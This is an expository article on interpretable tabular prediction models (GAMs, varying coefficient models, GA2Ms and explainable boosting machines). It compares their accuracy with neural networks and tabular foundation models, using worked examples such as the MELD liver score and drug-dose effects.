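# Interpretable additive models with varying coefficients: accuracy against neural networks on tabular data, and use in oversight

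## Tabular prediction and the choice between interpretable and opaque models

Tabular data is data in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet. Each row is one case, such as a borrower, a patient or an insured car, and each column holds one input, or feature, such as income or age. A prediction model for tabular data takes a new row and estimates something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, note that swapping two columns loses no information, unlike swapping pixels in an image. They give this as the reason models that treat each feature separately remain competitive on tabular data.

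Some of these models are interpretable, or glass-box, meaning that a person can read the rule that produces the prediction without a second model to explain it. Others are opaque because their rule is a set of numbers too large and too entangled for anyone to follow. Varying coefficient models, which predict with a weighted sum whose weights depend on other features, are interpretable, at least in their simpler forms. So are their close relatives, generalised additive models.

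Many important decisions depend on predictions from tabular data. Banks estimate each borrower's probability of default and use it to price loans, calculate the capital they must hold under the international Basel rules, and set provisions for expected losses (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, 2026). Linear and logistic models remain the reference for credit risk among regulators and the industry, despite decades of competition from machine learning. Car insurers set premiums from tables of drivers, vehicles and past claims. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) of the United States ranks adults waiting for a liver by their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which estimates the risk of dying on the waiting list within 90 days. HRSA's federal notice *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March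 25* (2026) shows that the score is still in use.

### From weighted sums to curves

The generalised linear model, or GLM, is a weighted sum with fixed weights:

g(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features of one row, the βs are weights that an analyst estimates from past cases, and μ is the expected value of the outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a probability. The link function g converts μ to a scale on which the features' contributions can be added. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but a weighted sum can be any number, so the usual link for yes-or-no outcomes is the log-odds, g(μ) = ln(μ / (1 − μ)). A sum of 0 then means a probability of 50%, a sum of 1 means 73%, and a sum of −2 means 12%. Adding 1 to the sum always multiplies the odds by 2.72, but it raises the probability by 23 percentage points when the sum starts at 0 and by only 3 when it starts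 at 3.

The original MELD score is small enough to work by hand. It uses three blood measurements: creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; bilirubin, which rises when the liver fails; and INR, which rises when blood clots slowly. *Comparison of Mortality Prediction Between the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease-3.0 (MELD-3.0)* gives the formula as

MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 ln(INR) + 6.43

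Any value below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4. The score only has to rank patients, so it can be the sum itself, with the link function g(μ) = μ. For a patient with creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL, bilirubin of 3.0 mg/dL and an INR of 1.5, the sum is as follows.

| Measurement | Value | Natural log | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 2.0 | 0.693 | 9.57 | 6.63 |
| Bilirubin | 3.0 | 1.099 | 3.78 | 4.15 |
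| INR | 1.5 | 0.405 | 11.20 | 4.54 |
| Constant | | | | 6.43 |
| Total | | | | about 21.8 |

In this form, MELD is linear in the logged measurements, each of which has one fixed weight. The same score can also be written as an additive model of the raw measurements, each of which has its own curve. The creatinine curve is flat up to 1 mg/dL, climbs by 6.6 points between 1 and 2, by 3.9 between 2 and 3 and by 2.8 between 3 and 4, then is flat again. The patient's creatinine of 2.0 still adds 6.6 points, and the total is still 21.8. A weighted sum of the raw measurements could not reproduce this curve, because it would have to add the same number of points for every extra mg/dL. A straight line through the two ends of the curve (4.4 points per mg/dL) would give this patient 4.4 points for creatinine instead of 6.6.

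In MELD, people chose the logarithm and the cut-offs. A generalised additive model, or GAM, leaves the choice of curve to the data:

g(μ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each f is a shape function, a curve that gives the contribution of one feature at each of its values. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) introduced the class in *Generalized Additive Models* as an extension of the GLM. They added up separate curves because one free-form function of all the features is hard to estimate when there are many features. An analyst can estimate a curve in one feature by averaging the outcomes of cases with similar values, but with many features, hardly any cases are similar in all of them. A window spanning a tenth of each feature's range covers a tenth of the space with one feature, a thousandth with three, and one ten-billionth with ten.

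Backfitting estimates the curves one feature at a time, starting with every curve at zero. For each feature, it subtracts the constant and all the other curves from the outcome, then smooths the remainder against that feature to get the new curve. It cycles through the features until the error stops falling. Each curve must average zero over the data, because otherwise adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another would change the curves without changing the predictions. For outcomes that need a link function, Hastie and Tibshirani placed this loop inside the repeated weighted regressions already used to fit GLMs.

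Their worked example uses data on 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The models predict five-year survival from age, year of operation and number of cancerous lymph nodes. Deviance, a measure of misfit, was 353.67 for a model with no features, 328.75 for the logistic GLM and 308.22 for the GAM. Some improvement was expected, because the GAM used about eight effective parameters to the GLM's four and deviance was measured on the same patients used to fit the models, but a drop of 20 for four extra parameters is still large. An earlier team of statisticians had built a formula for the same data by hand, with a cubic in age and a logarithm of the node count, and its deviance was 302.30. Backfitting produced curves much like the earlier team's without anyone having to choose the cubic or the logarithm in advance.

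That handmade formula also contained a term that multiplied age by year of operation. This is an interaction, a part of the prediction that depends on two features jointly and that a separate curve for each feature cannot reproduce. A plain GAM has no interactions, though analysts can add surfaces for chosen pairs of features. MELD also gained interactions. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* explains a revision, starting in July 2023, that makes the weight on bilirubin depend on sodium, which is a simple case of a varying coefficient. The revision also gives female candidates 1.33 extra points. The old score had understated the risk of many women because creatinine runs low in people with little muscle, an error that came from a single term anyone could look up.

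### Three kinds of opaque model

A neural network turns the row into a list of numbers and passes it through layers. Each unit in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of all the features and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as setting negative results to zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and the last layer produces the prediction. Training gradually adjusts all the weights to reduce the error on the labelled rows. Stacked layers can approximate almost any interaction without an analyst having to name it, but no weight has a meaning of its own. A modest network with 20 features and two layers of 256 units has more than 71,000 weights, where a GLM on the same table has 21, and the effect of age on the prediction is spread over all of them.

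A boosted tree ensemble predicts by summing the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sends a row through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature ("is income above 30,000?"), to a leaf that holds a number. Boosting fits one tree, fits a second to the errors that remain, and repeats this, often for hundreds of rounds. A random forest instead averages trees that each learned from a different part of the data. A person can read any single boosted tree, but hardly the sum of several hundred. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known boosting programs. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), boosted trees were the reliable default on tables for decades, until tabular foundation models displaced them on small and medium-sized benchmarks within about a year.

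A tabular foundation model is a network trained beforehand on other tables. As Baesens and colleagues describe it, the developers write a generator that produces artificial datasets, often from random causal models. They draw millions of tables from it, hide some of the labels in each, and train one transformer (the type of network that also underlies language models) to fill in the hidden labels from the visible ones. The network learns a general method of inference from labelled rows. To use it on a new table, one supplies the labelled rows as context together with the row to be predicted, and the network makes its prediction in a single pass, with no change to its weights. This moves computation from training to prediction. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that every prediction runs over the whole context, and that the computation required grows with the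 square of the number of context rows. Later designs and caching have reduced this computation. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, run a model of this kind on tables of about a million rows, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which has 220 million parameters, ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark.

### Explanations produced afterwards

People who want the accuracy of an opaque model and some account of its decisions usually use post hoc explanation, in which a separate method describes a prediction after the model has made it. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It treats the features as becoming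 known one at a time, measures how much each one shifts the expected prediction, and averages these shifts over all possible orders. The resulting values add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

Even exact SHAP values for a decision may not show which model made it. Suppose a lender's model gives a risk score of 1 to applicants with both a missed payment and high debt, and 0 to everyone else. Suppose also that half of all applicants have a missed payment and, independently, half have high debt, so the average score is 0.25. For an applicant with both, the missed payment raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5 if it comes first, and from 0.5 to 1 if it comes after the debt. Its SHAP value is the average of these two increases, 0.375, and high debt has the same value. A second, additive model starts at 0.25, adds 0.375 for each risk factor present, and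 subtracts 0.375 for each one absent. It gives this applicant the same score and SHAP values, but it gives an applicant with a missed payment and low debt a score of 0.25, while the lender's model gives 0.

LIME and SHAP in their general forms only query the model from outside, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists three ways their explanations can go wrong as a result. LIME's straight-line approximation fails where the model's output bends sharply. SHAP splits credit among correlated features according to their correlation, so the influence of a protected attribute such as sex can be attributed to a proxy. And the owner of a biased model can have a harmless substitute answer the explainer's queries. Not all of these problems apply to every model. For tree ensembles, Seet and colleagues note that a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP computes the values exactly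 and efficiently from the trees themselves.

The underlying problem remains that these methods do not use their scores to make predictions, as *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) points out. In a GAM, by contrast, the 6.6 points for creatinine are part of the sum that produces the prediction, so the explanation cannot diverge from the prediction. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued on such grounds that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

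### What it means to match a neural network

That argument is easy to accept if an interpretable model predicts as well as an opaque one and people can still read it at that level of accuracy, but both conditions need careful checking.

Whether an interpretable model predicts as well as a neural network depends on whether the network was trained only on the table at hand or is a pretrained foundation model. Eisenberg and colleagues list the two kinds separately in their benchmarks. On the 38 datasets of TabArena-Lite, the explainable boosting machine (a GAM fitted by boosting, by default with some pairwise surfaces) classified 86.5% of cases correctly. This matched the four networks trained on each table separately, which scored between 85.5% and 86.2%, but was below the 88.0% of the foundation model TabICLv2. On the 181 datasets of TALENT, the explainable boosting machine did worse than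 both kinds of network. The comparison used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, which probably favors the foundation models, because in the credit data of Baesens and colleagues the lead of such models was largest on small samples and shrank as rows were added.

*Beyond IID* (2026) found that pretrained foundation models did well up to about 100,000 training rows but fell behind carefully tuned conventional methods on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test cases come from groups absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed those gaps, but in results from its developer, Prior Labs, tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still perform better on grouped, time-ordered and large tables.

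On some tables, interpretable models are practically as accurate as opaque ones. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case. Without two features that are mostly consequences of a heart diagnosis, the explainable boosting machine and a neural network both reached 0.843, a foundation model 0.844 and logistic regression 0.841. The table evidently contained few patterns that only a more flexible model could capture.

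Which model is best also depends on the measure. Across 14 credit datasets, Baesens and colleagues found that TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best, with an AUC of 0.764 against 0.750 for CatBoost. But it underestimated the average default rate in all 14, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by less than 0.1. A bank can ignore this error if it only ranks applicants, but has to correct for it if it sets aside capital based on the estimates.

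How easily a doctor can interpret a weighted sum depends largely on how freely the modeller lets its weights vary to gain accuracy. The MELD score for liver disease fits on one line, and so does its revision, in which one weight varies with the patient's sodium level. A doctor can check any patient against either formula, including patients who have not yet come in. If a large network instead sets every weight afresh for each row from all the features, the doctor can still read a short weighted sum for the current patient. But there is no longer a short formula that covers every other patient, and the sum does not show why the network produced those weights.

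## How a varying coefficient model works

A varying coefficient model, or VCM, keeps the weighted sum of a GLM but replaces each fixed weight with a function. Hastie and Tibshirani gave the general form in *Varying-Coefficient Models* (1993), seven years after their paper on GAMs:

g(μ) = β₀(z) + β₁(z)x₁ + β₂(z)x₂ + … + βₚ(z)xₚ

Here μ, g and the xs mean the same as in a GLM. The weights depend on the variables z, called effect modifiers. Each β is a coefficient function that takes a row's effect modifiers and returns the weight for that row. To make a prediction, the model computes the weights from z and then the weighted sum of the xs. *Statistical methods with varying coefficient models* (Fan and Zhang, 2008) traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu, who wanted to extend local regression from one variable to several.

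An effect modifier can be one of the features or a variable that appears nowhere else in the model. *A Pliable Lasso* (Tibshirani and Friedman, 2018) gives sex, age, time and patient identity as examples. In the revised MELD score, sodium is the effect modifier for the weight on bilirubin.

### A dose whose effect depends on age

Suppose an analyst wants to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's systolic blood pressure, in mmHg, from the daily dose and the patient's age. With age as the only effect modifier, the model is

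expected fall = β₀(age) + β₁(age) × dose

Suppose also that the true relationship has this form, with the values below.

| Age | β₀ (fall without the drug) | β₁ (extra fall per mg) | Fall at 10 mg | Fall at 20 mg | Fall at 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0.2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 13 | 23 |
| 80 | 2 | 0.6 | 8 | 14 | 26 |

For a 60-year-old on 20 mg, the prediction is 3 + 0.5 × 20 = 13 mmHg. Doubling the dose to 40 mg adds 4 mmHg to the prediction at age 40 but 12 mmHg at age 80.

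A GLM has to use one slope for everyone. In a trial with equal numbers of patients in each of the nine combinations of age and dose, that slope is the average of the slopes for the three ages, 0.43 per mg, so doubling the dose from 20 to 40 mg adds 8.7 mmHg to the predicted fall at every age. A GAM can fit curves for dose and age, but it still adds the two effects together, so the extra dose also contributes 8.7 mmHg at every age. On 40 mg, the GAM predicts a fall of 15.9 mmHg for a 40-year-old (the true value is 12) and 23.2 mmHg for an 80-year-old (the true value is 26).

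A doctor can check the VCM by plotting β₀ and β₁ against age. Those two curves are the whole model, so they determine its predictions for every patient, including patients on doses that nobody in the trial received. If older people clear the drug more slowly, the doctor would expect β₁ to rise with age, and a sudden dip at 70 would be a reason to recheck the data.

At any one age, the predicted fall is still linear in the dose. The model predicts a fall of 83 mmHg for a 60-year-old on 160 mg, although the effect of most drugs levels off as the dose rises. To allow for this, the analyst can replace the dose with its logarithm or let the dose's coefficient vary with the dose. In *A tree-based varying coefficient model*, Zakrisson and Lindholm (2024) point out that a coefficient function captures non-linear effects when a feature is among its own effect modifiers.

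Whether a coefficient needs to vary can depend on the link function. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a side effect, from 2% to 4% in young patients and from 10% to 20% in old ones. With an identity link, which models the probability directly, the drug adds 2 percentage points for young patients and 10 for old ones, so its coefficient has to vary with age. With a log link, it adds ln 2, or about 0.69, for both groups, so a fixed coefficient is enough.

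### Older models as special cases

Hastie and Tibshirani showed that several familiar models are special cases of the VCM, as Zhou and Hooker (2019) recount in *Tree Boosted Varying Coefficient Models*. If every coefficient function is constant, the VCM is a GLM. If only the intercept β₀ varies, it is a partially linear model, g(μ) = f(z) + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. An analyst might use this model to let blood pressure depend on age in any way while summarising the drug's effect in a single number.

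A varying coefficient model becomes a GAM when every x equals 1 and each coefficient function has its own effect modifier, because the sum is then β₁(z₁) + β₂(z₂) + … + βₚ(zₚ). It also becomes a GAM when each feature modifies only its own coefficient. Each term βⱼ(xⱼ)xⱼ is then a curve that passes through zero, such as x² when the coefficient equals x, and the intercept accounts for any constant shift.

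In a time-varying model, the effect modifier is the date or the time since some event. Fan and Zhang give the example of infant mortality in China. A standard logistic regression gives each risk factor the same weight in every year, which is implausible because China has changed so much since 1949. Letting the weights vary over time keeps the logistic regression that researchers already understand and shows when each factor became more or less important.

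If the effect modifier is a category, such as region, a coefficient function is a list with one number per category. When every coefficient depends on region, the VCM is equivalent to a separate regression for each region. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, describe separate fitting as the way of handling group differences that needs the most data, because each group's estimates use only its own rows. A smooth coefficient function of age needs fewer rows at each age, because data from 59-year-olds and 61-year-olds also inform the estimate for 60-year-olds.

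Researchers also use VCMs to study cause and effect. If the only feature is whether a patient received a treatment, that feature's coefficient function is the effect of the treatment on each type of patient. The Bayesian causal forest, a popular method for finding who benefits from a treatment, is a VCM of this kind (Ghosh, Bhogale and Deshpande, 2025, *Fitting sparse high-dimensional varying-coefficient models with Bayesian regression tree ensembles*).

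### Classical ways to estimate coefficient functions

Kernel-weighted local regression estimates the coefficients at one value of the effect modifier at a time. To find them at age 60, it runs a regression in which patients close to 60 count the most. Fan and Zhang write this for a single effect modifier u as choosing the numbers aⱼ and bⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ [yᵢ − Σⱼ (aⱼ + bⱼ(uᵢ − u)) xᵢⱼ]² K((uᵢ − u)/h)

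The outer sum runs over the rows i, and one of the xs is a constant 1 for the intercept. The number aⱼ is the estimate of βⱼ(u), and bⱼ allows the coefficient to slope as age moves away from u. The kernel K sets the weights, and is usually K(t) = 0.75(1 − t²) for t between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. With u at 60 and a bandwidth h of 10 years, a 65-year-old gets three quarters of the weight of a 60-year-old, and a 70-year-old gets none. The analyst repeats the regression at many ages and joins the estimates to draw each coefficient function.

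Increasing the bandwidth h puts more patients in each regression, so the random variance falls as 1/h, but it also blurs real changes with age, and this systematic error grows as h². Going from 10 to 20 years therefore halves the variance but quadruples the systematic error. Analysts usually try several bandwidths and keep the one that best predicts rows left out of the fit. If one coefficient changes quickly with age and another slowly, no single bandwidth is right for both. Fan and Zhang therefore start with a small bandwidth and then smooth the slowly changing coefficient a second time with a larger one.

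With splines, the whole model can be fitted as a single large regression. The analyst writes each coefficient function as a weighted sum of fixed smooth bumps, for example β₁(age) = c₁B₁(age) + … + c₈B₈(age), where each B covers part of the age range. Multiplying by the dose gives c₁[B₁(age) × dose] + … + c₈[B₈(age) × dose], which is a weighted sum of eight new columns. A model with ten features and an intercept has 88 such columns. To stop the curves from following noise, a penalised spline adds a penalty for curvature, λ∫β₁″(u)²du, to the squared error. A very large λ forces β₁ to be a straight line in age, so its term in the model contains only the dose and the product of dose and age. A smaller λ lets the curve bend more.

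Backfitting suits models in which different coefficients have different effect modifiers. As in a GAM, it fits one function at a time to what the other terms leave unexplained. For the dose term, this remainder is roughly β₁(age) × dose. Dividing it by the dose gives a noisy estimate of β₁ for each patient, and smoothing these estimates against age gives the new curve. Patients on larger doses should get more weight in the smoothing, because the same error in blood pressure distorts their estimates less. An error of 4 mmHg shifts the estimate by 0.1 for a patient on 40 mg and by 0.4 for one on 10 mg. Each patient's weight should be the square of the dose, so the first patient counts 16 times as much as the second.

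None of these methods can recover an effect if the feature does not vary among similar patients. If every 80-year-old in the trial took 20 mg, their data cannot separate β₀(80) from β₁(80), and any estimate of the slope at that age would have to come from younger patients and an assumption of smoothness. *Flexible generalized varying coefficient regression models* (Lee, Mammen and Park, 2012) gives a general version of this condition, which is that features that interact with the same effect modifier must not be exact combinations of one another at any of its values.

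### Why many effect modifiers make estimation hard

These methods work well with one effect modifier and badly with ten, partly because more modifiers require more data. Ghosh and colleagues show that, for their method, the squared error of a coefficient function that depends on s effect modifiers shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−2α/(2α + s)), where N is the number of rows and α measures how smooth the function is. This is close to the best rate any method can guarantee. If the function's steepness is limited but its shape is otherwise unrestricted (α = 1), halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as many rows with one effect modifier, 11 times as many with five and 64 times as many with ten.

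Kernel methods also require a lot of computation when there are several effect modifiers, because each modifier needs its own bandwidth and the standard software tunes the bandwidths by refitting the model with one row left out at a time. Deshpande, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *VCBART*, found this computationally prohibitive for the US Health and Retirement Study, which tests the memory and reasoning of older Americans every two years. Their data included 27,844 test scores from 4,167 people and 16 potential effect modifiers, including age, race and marital status. Earlier researchers had modeled the effect of childhood circumstances as changing linearly with age, mostly for computational convenience.

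Deshpande and colleagues instead built each coefficient function from a sum of small decision trees. They found that childhood circumstances and education had small effects on later scores, and that these effects did not change with age. The effects of physical health in midlife tended to vary with age, race and marital status. A fitted VCM can thus show whether a coefficient varies at all.

An analyst usually does not know which variables modify which coefficients. With 20 features, there are 380 ways to pair a feature with a possible effect modifier. *Tree-Structured Modelling of Varying Coefficients* (Berger, Tutz and Schmid, 2017) introduces a method that searches these pairs automatically. The method tries splitting each coefficient in two at every threshold of every other feature and keeps the split that improves the fit the most. It then shuffles the values of that effect modifier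 many times to test whether chance could produce an equally good split, and it stops when no split passes the test.

In an illustration with 400 simulated rows, the true coefficient of one feature was 0.4 when a second feature was below 0.2. Above that, it was either 1.0 or 1.6, depending on a third feature. Berger and colleagues' method found this structure and represented it as an easy-to-read tree with three leaves. It estimated the three coefficients as 0.32, 1.04 and 1.51, and the threshold as 0.09.

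Another way to handle many effect modifiers is to limit the shape of the coefficient functions. Lee and colleagues make each coefficient a sum of curves, one per effect modifier, and prove that one can then estimate every curve about as fast as if it were the only one. Tibshirani and Friedman restrict the curves to straight lines. Boosted trees and neural networks handle many effect modifiers with fewer limits on the shape.

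### What each restriction allows

The limits on a coefficient function determine which interactions a VCM can express and how much a person has to read. The table uses the dose coefficient as an example and is ordered from the strictest limits to no limits.

| Coefficient of the dose | What the model can express | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | No interaction with the dose | One number |
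| A straight line in age | The product of dose and age | Two numbers |
| Any curve in age | A pairwise interaction that is linear in the dose | One curve |
| A curve in age plus a curve in kidney function | Two pairwise interactions, both linear in the dose | Two curves |
| Any joint function of age and kidney function | A three-way interaction, linear in the dose | One surface |
| Any function of all features, including the dose | Any smooth function | A separate weight for each patient |

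Weights that vary linearly with the effect modifiers can be enough. Tibshirani and Friedman predicted how well strains of HIV resist the drug 3TC from mutations at 217 sites in 1,057 samples. They used the mutations most strongly associated with resistance as effect modifiers, so each interaction was a product of two mutations. They allowed a mutation's weight to vary only if the mutation had a weight of its own. The fitted model was a short list of mutations and pairs of mutations. Its error on new samples was somewhat lower than that of the lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero.

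When each coefficient has one effect modifier, it matters which feature is the modifier and which is multiplied by the coefficient. The term β₁(age) × dose can be nonlinear in age but is linear in dose, and β₂(dose) × age is the reverse. Lee and colleagues show that some functions need both terms. Even a model with both terms and a separate curve for each feature cannot express every pairwise interaction. For instance, it cannot reproduce a risk that jumps only for patients who are over 70 and take more than 30 mg, because that pattern has a threshold in both features. A model that fits an unrestricted surface over age and dose could reproduce it.

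Adding a curve for age to a curve for kidney function can give the wrong coefficient for older patients with weak kidneys. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 0.2 mmHg per mg in healthy younger patients, by 0.4 in those over 70 with healthy kidneys, and by 0.5 in younger patients with weak kidneys. The sum of curves then has to predict 0.7 for patients over 70 with weak kidneys. If the true figure is 1.5 because the drug accumulates in these patients, only a joint function of age and kidney function can fit all four groups. The drawback is that a joint function has to be read from a surface instead of two curves, and with three or more effect modifiers no single plot shows the whole coefficient function.

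### Any smooth function is a varying coefficient model

With no limits at all, a VCM can reproduce any smooth prediction function exactly. Let f(x) be such a function of p features, on the scale of the link function. Take one row x and move towards it in a straight line from the point where every feature is zero. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the position is tx and the function's value is f(tx). By the chain rule, the value changes at the rate

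d/dt f(tx) = x₁ ∂₁f(tx) + x₂ ∂₂f(tx) + … + xₚ ∂ₚf(tx)

where ∂ⱼf is the derivative of f with respect to the j-th feature. Adding up these changes from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change:

f(x) − f(0) = Σⱼ xⱼ ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf(tx) dt

Each integral depends only on x, so it is a coefficient function βⱼ(x). With f(0) as a constant intercept, f(x) = f(0) + β₁(x)x₁ + … + βₚ(x)xₚ. This is a varying coefficient model in which every feature is an effect modifier for every coefficient.

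For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², its derivatives at the point tx are t²x₂² and 2t²x₁x₂, and integrating over t gives β₁ = x₂²/3 and β₂ = 2x₁x₂/3. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the coefficients are 3 and 4, and the weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 18, which equals f(2, 3) = 2 × 3². Other coefficients, such as 9 and 0, give the same prediction.

The derivation applies to any neural network with smooth activation functions, so such a network is already a varying coefficient model (VCM). Rewriting the network in this form doesn't make it simpler, because the coefficient functions are averages of the network's derivatives, and computing them requires running the network at many points between zero and the input row.

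Researchers already use this identity to explain neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, a post hoc explanation that gives each feature the contribution

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here x′ is a baseline chosen by the analyst, such as a black image or an average patient. When the baseline is zero, the contribution of feature j is exactly βⱼ(x)xⱼ. The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They approximate the integral with 20 to 300 runs of the network.

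They average the derivative over the whole path because its value at the end can be misleading. In one of their examples, f(x) rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, which would suggest that the feature contributed nothing to a prediction of 1. The average derivative from x = 0 to x = 2 is ½, and ½ × 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

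### Networks that are already piecewise linear

A ReLU network is one whose hidden units set negative results to zero. Its prediction function has kinks, so it is not smooth, but its link to VCMs is even more direct. For a given row of data, each hidden unit is either on or off. Rows that switch on the same units form a region, within which the network is a weighted sum with fixed weights. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) computes these weights by setting the weight-matrix rows that belong to switched-off units to zero, then multiplying the matrices together. A ReLU network is therefore a VCM whose coefficients and intercept are constant within each region and change at the borders.

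Suppose a network with two hidden units computes f(x₁, x₂) = 2 max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 4). At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, only the first unit is on, and the prediction is 2x₁ − 2 = 2. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, both units are on, and the prediction is x₁ − x₂ + 2 = 3. The weight on x₁ has changed from 2 to 1, and the weight on x₂ from 0 to −1. Another way to get weights for the second point is to average the derivatives along the straight line to it from the origin. This gives weights of 1.13 and −0.2 with no intercept, and 1.13 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 is also 3, up to rounding.

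The averages can be undefined for ReLU networks in special cases. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the derivatives may not exist along the path. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ equals x₂, including at every point on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Any two weights that add up to 1 give the right prediction there, but nothing in the function determines which pair to use.

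Conversely, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces is the output of some ReLU network. So if a VCM's coefficients are constant within each of finitely many regions, and its predictions do not jump at the borders, some ReLU network makes exactly the same predictions.

Whether people can read such a model depends on how many regions it has. A tree like Berger and colleagues' has a few regions, with borders such as "age above 70". Sudjianto and colleagues' toy network, with two inputs and six hidden units, has 22, and the possible number grows exponentially with the number of inputs and layers. A network's borders are also hard to put into words, because they are conditions on weighted sums of all the features. In large networks, Sudjianto and colleagues found some regions that contained a single training row. The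 weighted sum for such a region is exact, but it describes the model's behavior for one known case and perhaps no others.

The unrestricted class contains every smooth network, so a VCM can be as accurate as a neural network, at least with enough data to fit it. But this doesn't imply that a readable VCM can be as accurate. That depends on whether a few curves or surfaces can capture the strong interactions in the data. If the effect of a dose depends only on age, restricting its coefficient to a curve in age loses no accuracy, and a doctor can check the entire model. If the effect also depends on kidney function, weight and a dozen other drugs, the analyst has to accept either less accurate predictions or a coefficient function that no one can view as a whole.

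## Additive models with pairwise interactions

A GA2M is a GAM with added surfaces for some pairs of features:

g(μ) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum has one curve per feature, and the second has one surface for each chosen pair of features. A person can view each surface as a heatmap. A surface can take any shape over its two features, so it can reproduce a risk that jumps only in patients who are over 70 and take more than 30 mg of a drug. A VCM with one effect modifier per coefficient can't reproduce this pattern. If every coefficient in a VCM is a sum of curves in single effect modifiers, the VCM is a special case of the GA2M.

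Each term in a GA2M uses at most two features, so a GA2M cannot represent the effect of a drug that accumulates only in older patients with weak kidneys. A VCM can represent this effect if the coefficient on dose depends jointly on age and kidney function.

Variables that are multiplied in a formula do not always interact. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, give the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The logarithm splits into 2 log x₁ + log x₃, so a GA2M needs a pairwise term only for x₂ and x₃.

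### How boosting fits the curves

The best-known program for fitting GA2Ms is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced as part of the InterpretML software package. An EBM sorts each feature's values into bins and starts with every curve at zero. It subtracts its current predictions from the outcomes, fits a very small tree to the remainders using only the first feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It then recalculates the remainders and does the same for the second feature, and so on in rotation.

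According to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page, the default tree has two leaves, so its output has a single step. Suppose that, on average, blood pressure falls by 3 mmHg more than predicted in patients over 62 and by 2 mmHg less than predicted in younger patients. At the default regression learning rate of 0.04, the tree raises the age curve by 0.12 mmHg above age 62 and lowers it by 0.08 mmHg below that age.

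Thousands of such steps add up to a detailed curve. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies EBMs to ground movement in earthquakes, gives 5,000 rounds as typical. Since each tree uses only one feature, the software can add up all the trees for age into one table with a number for each bin. An ordinary boosted ensemble can't be reduced to one table per feature because its trees mix features. To make a prediction, the EBM looks up one number per term and adds them. By default, the software repeats the training on 14 different splits of the data and averages the results, which smooths the curves and provides error bars.

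InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* page explains that the learning rate is low so that the order of the features hardly matters. If two columns were identical, a learning rate of 1 would give the first column the whole effect. At a rate of η, the first column ends up with 1/(2 − η) of the effect. At the default rate for classification, 0.015, that share is 50.4%, so the two columns' curves look almost the same.

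The default now takes ten greedy steps, each on the feature that improves the fit most, for each step of the rotation. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, version 0.5.1 (February 2024) added the greedy steps and an initial smoothing phase. These changes can improve accuracy, but the same data may give different curves in different versions of the software.

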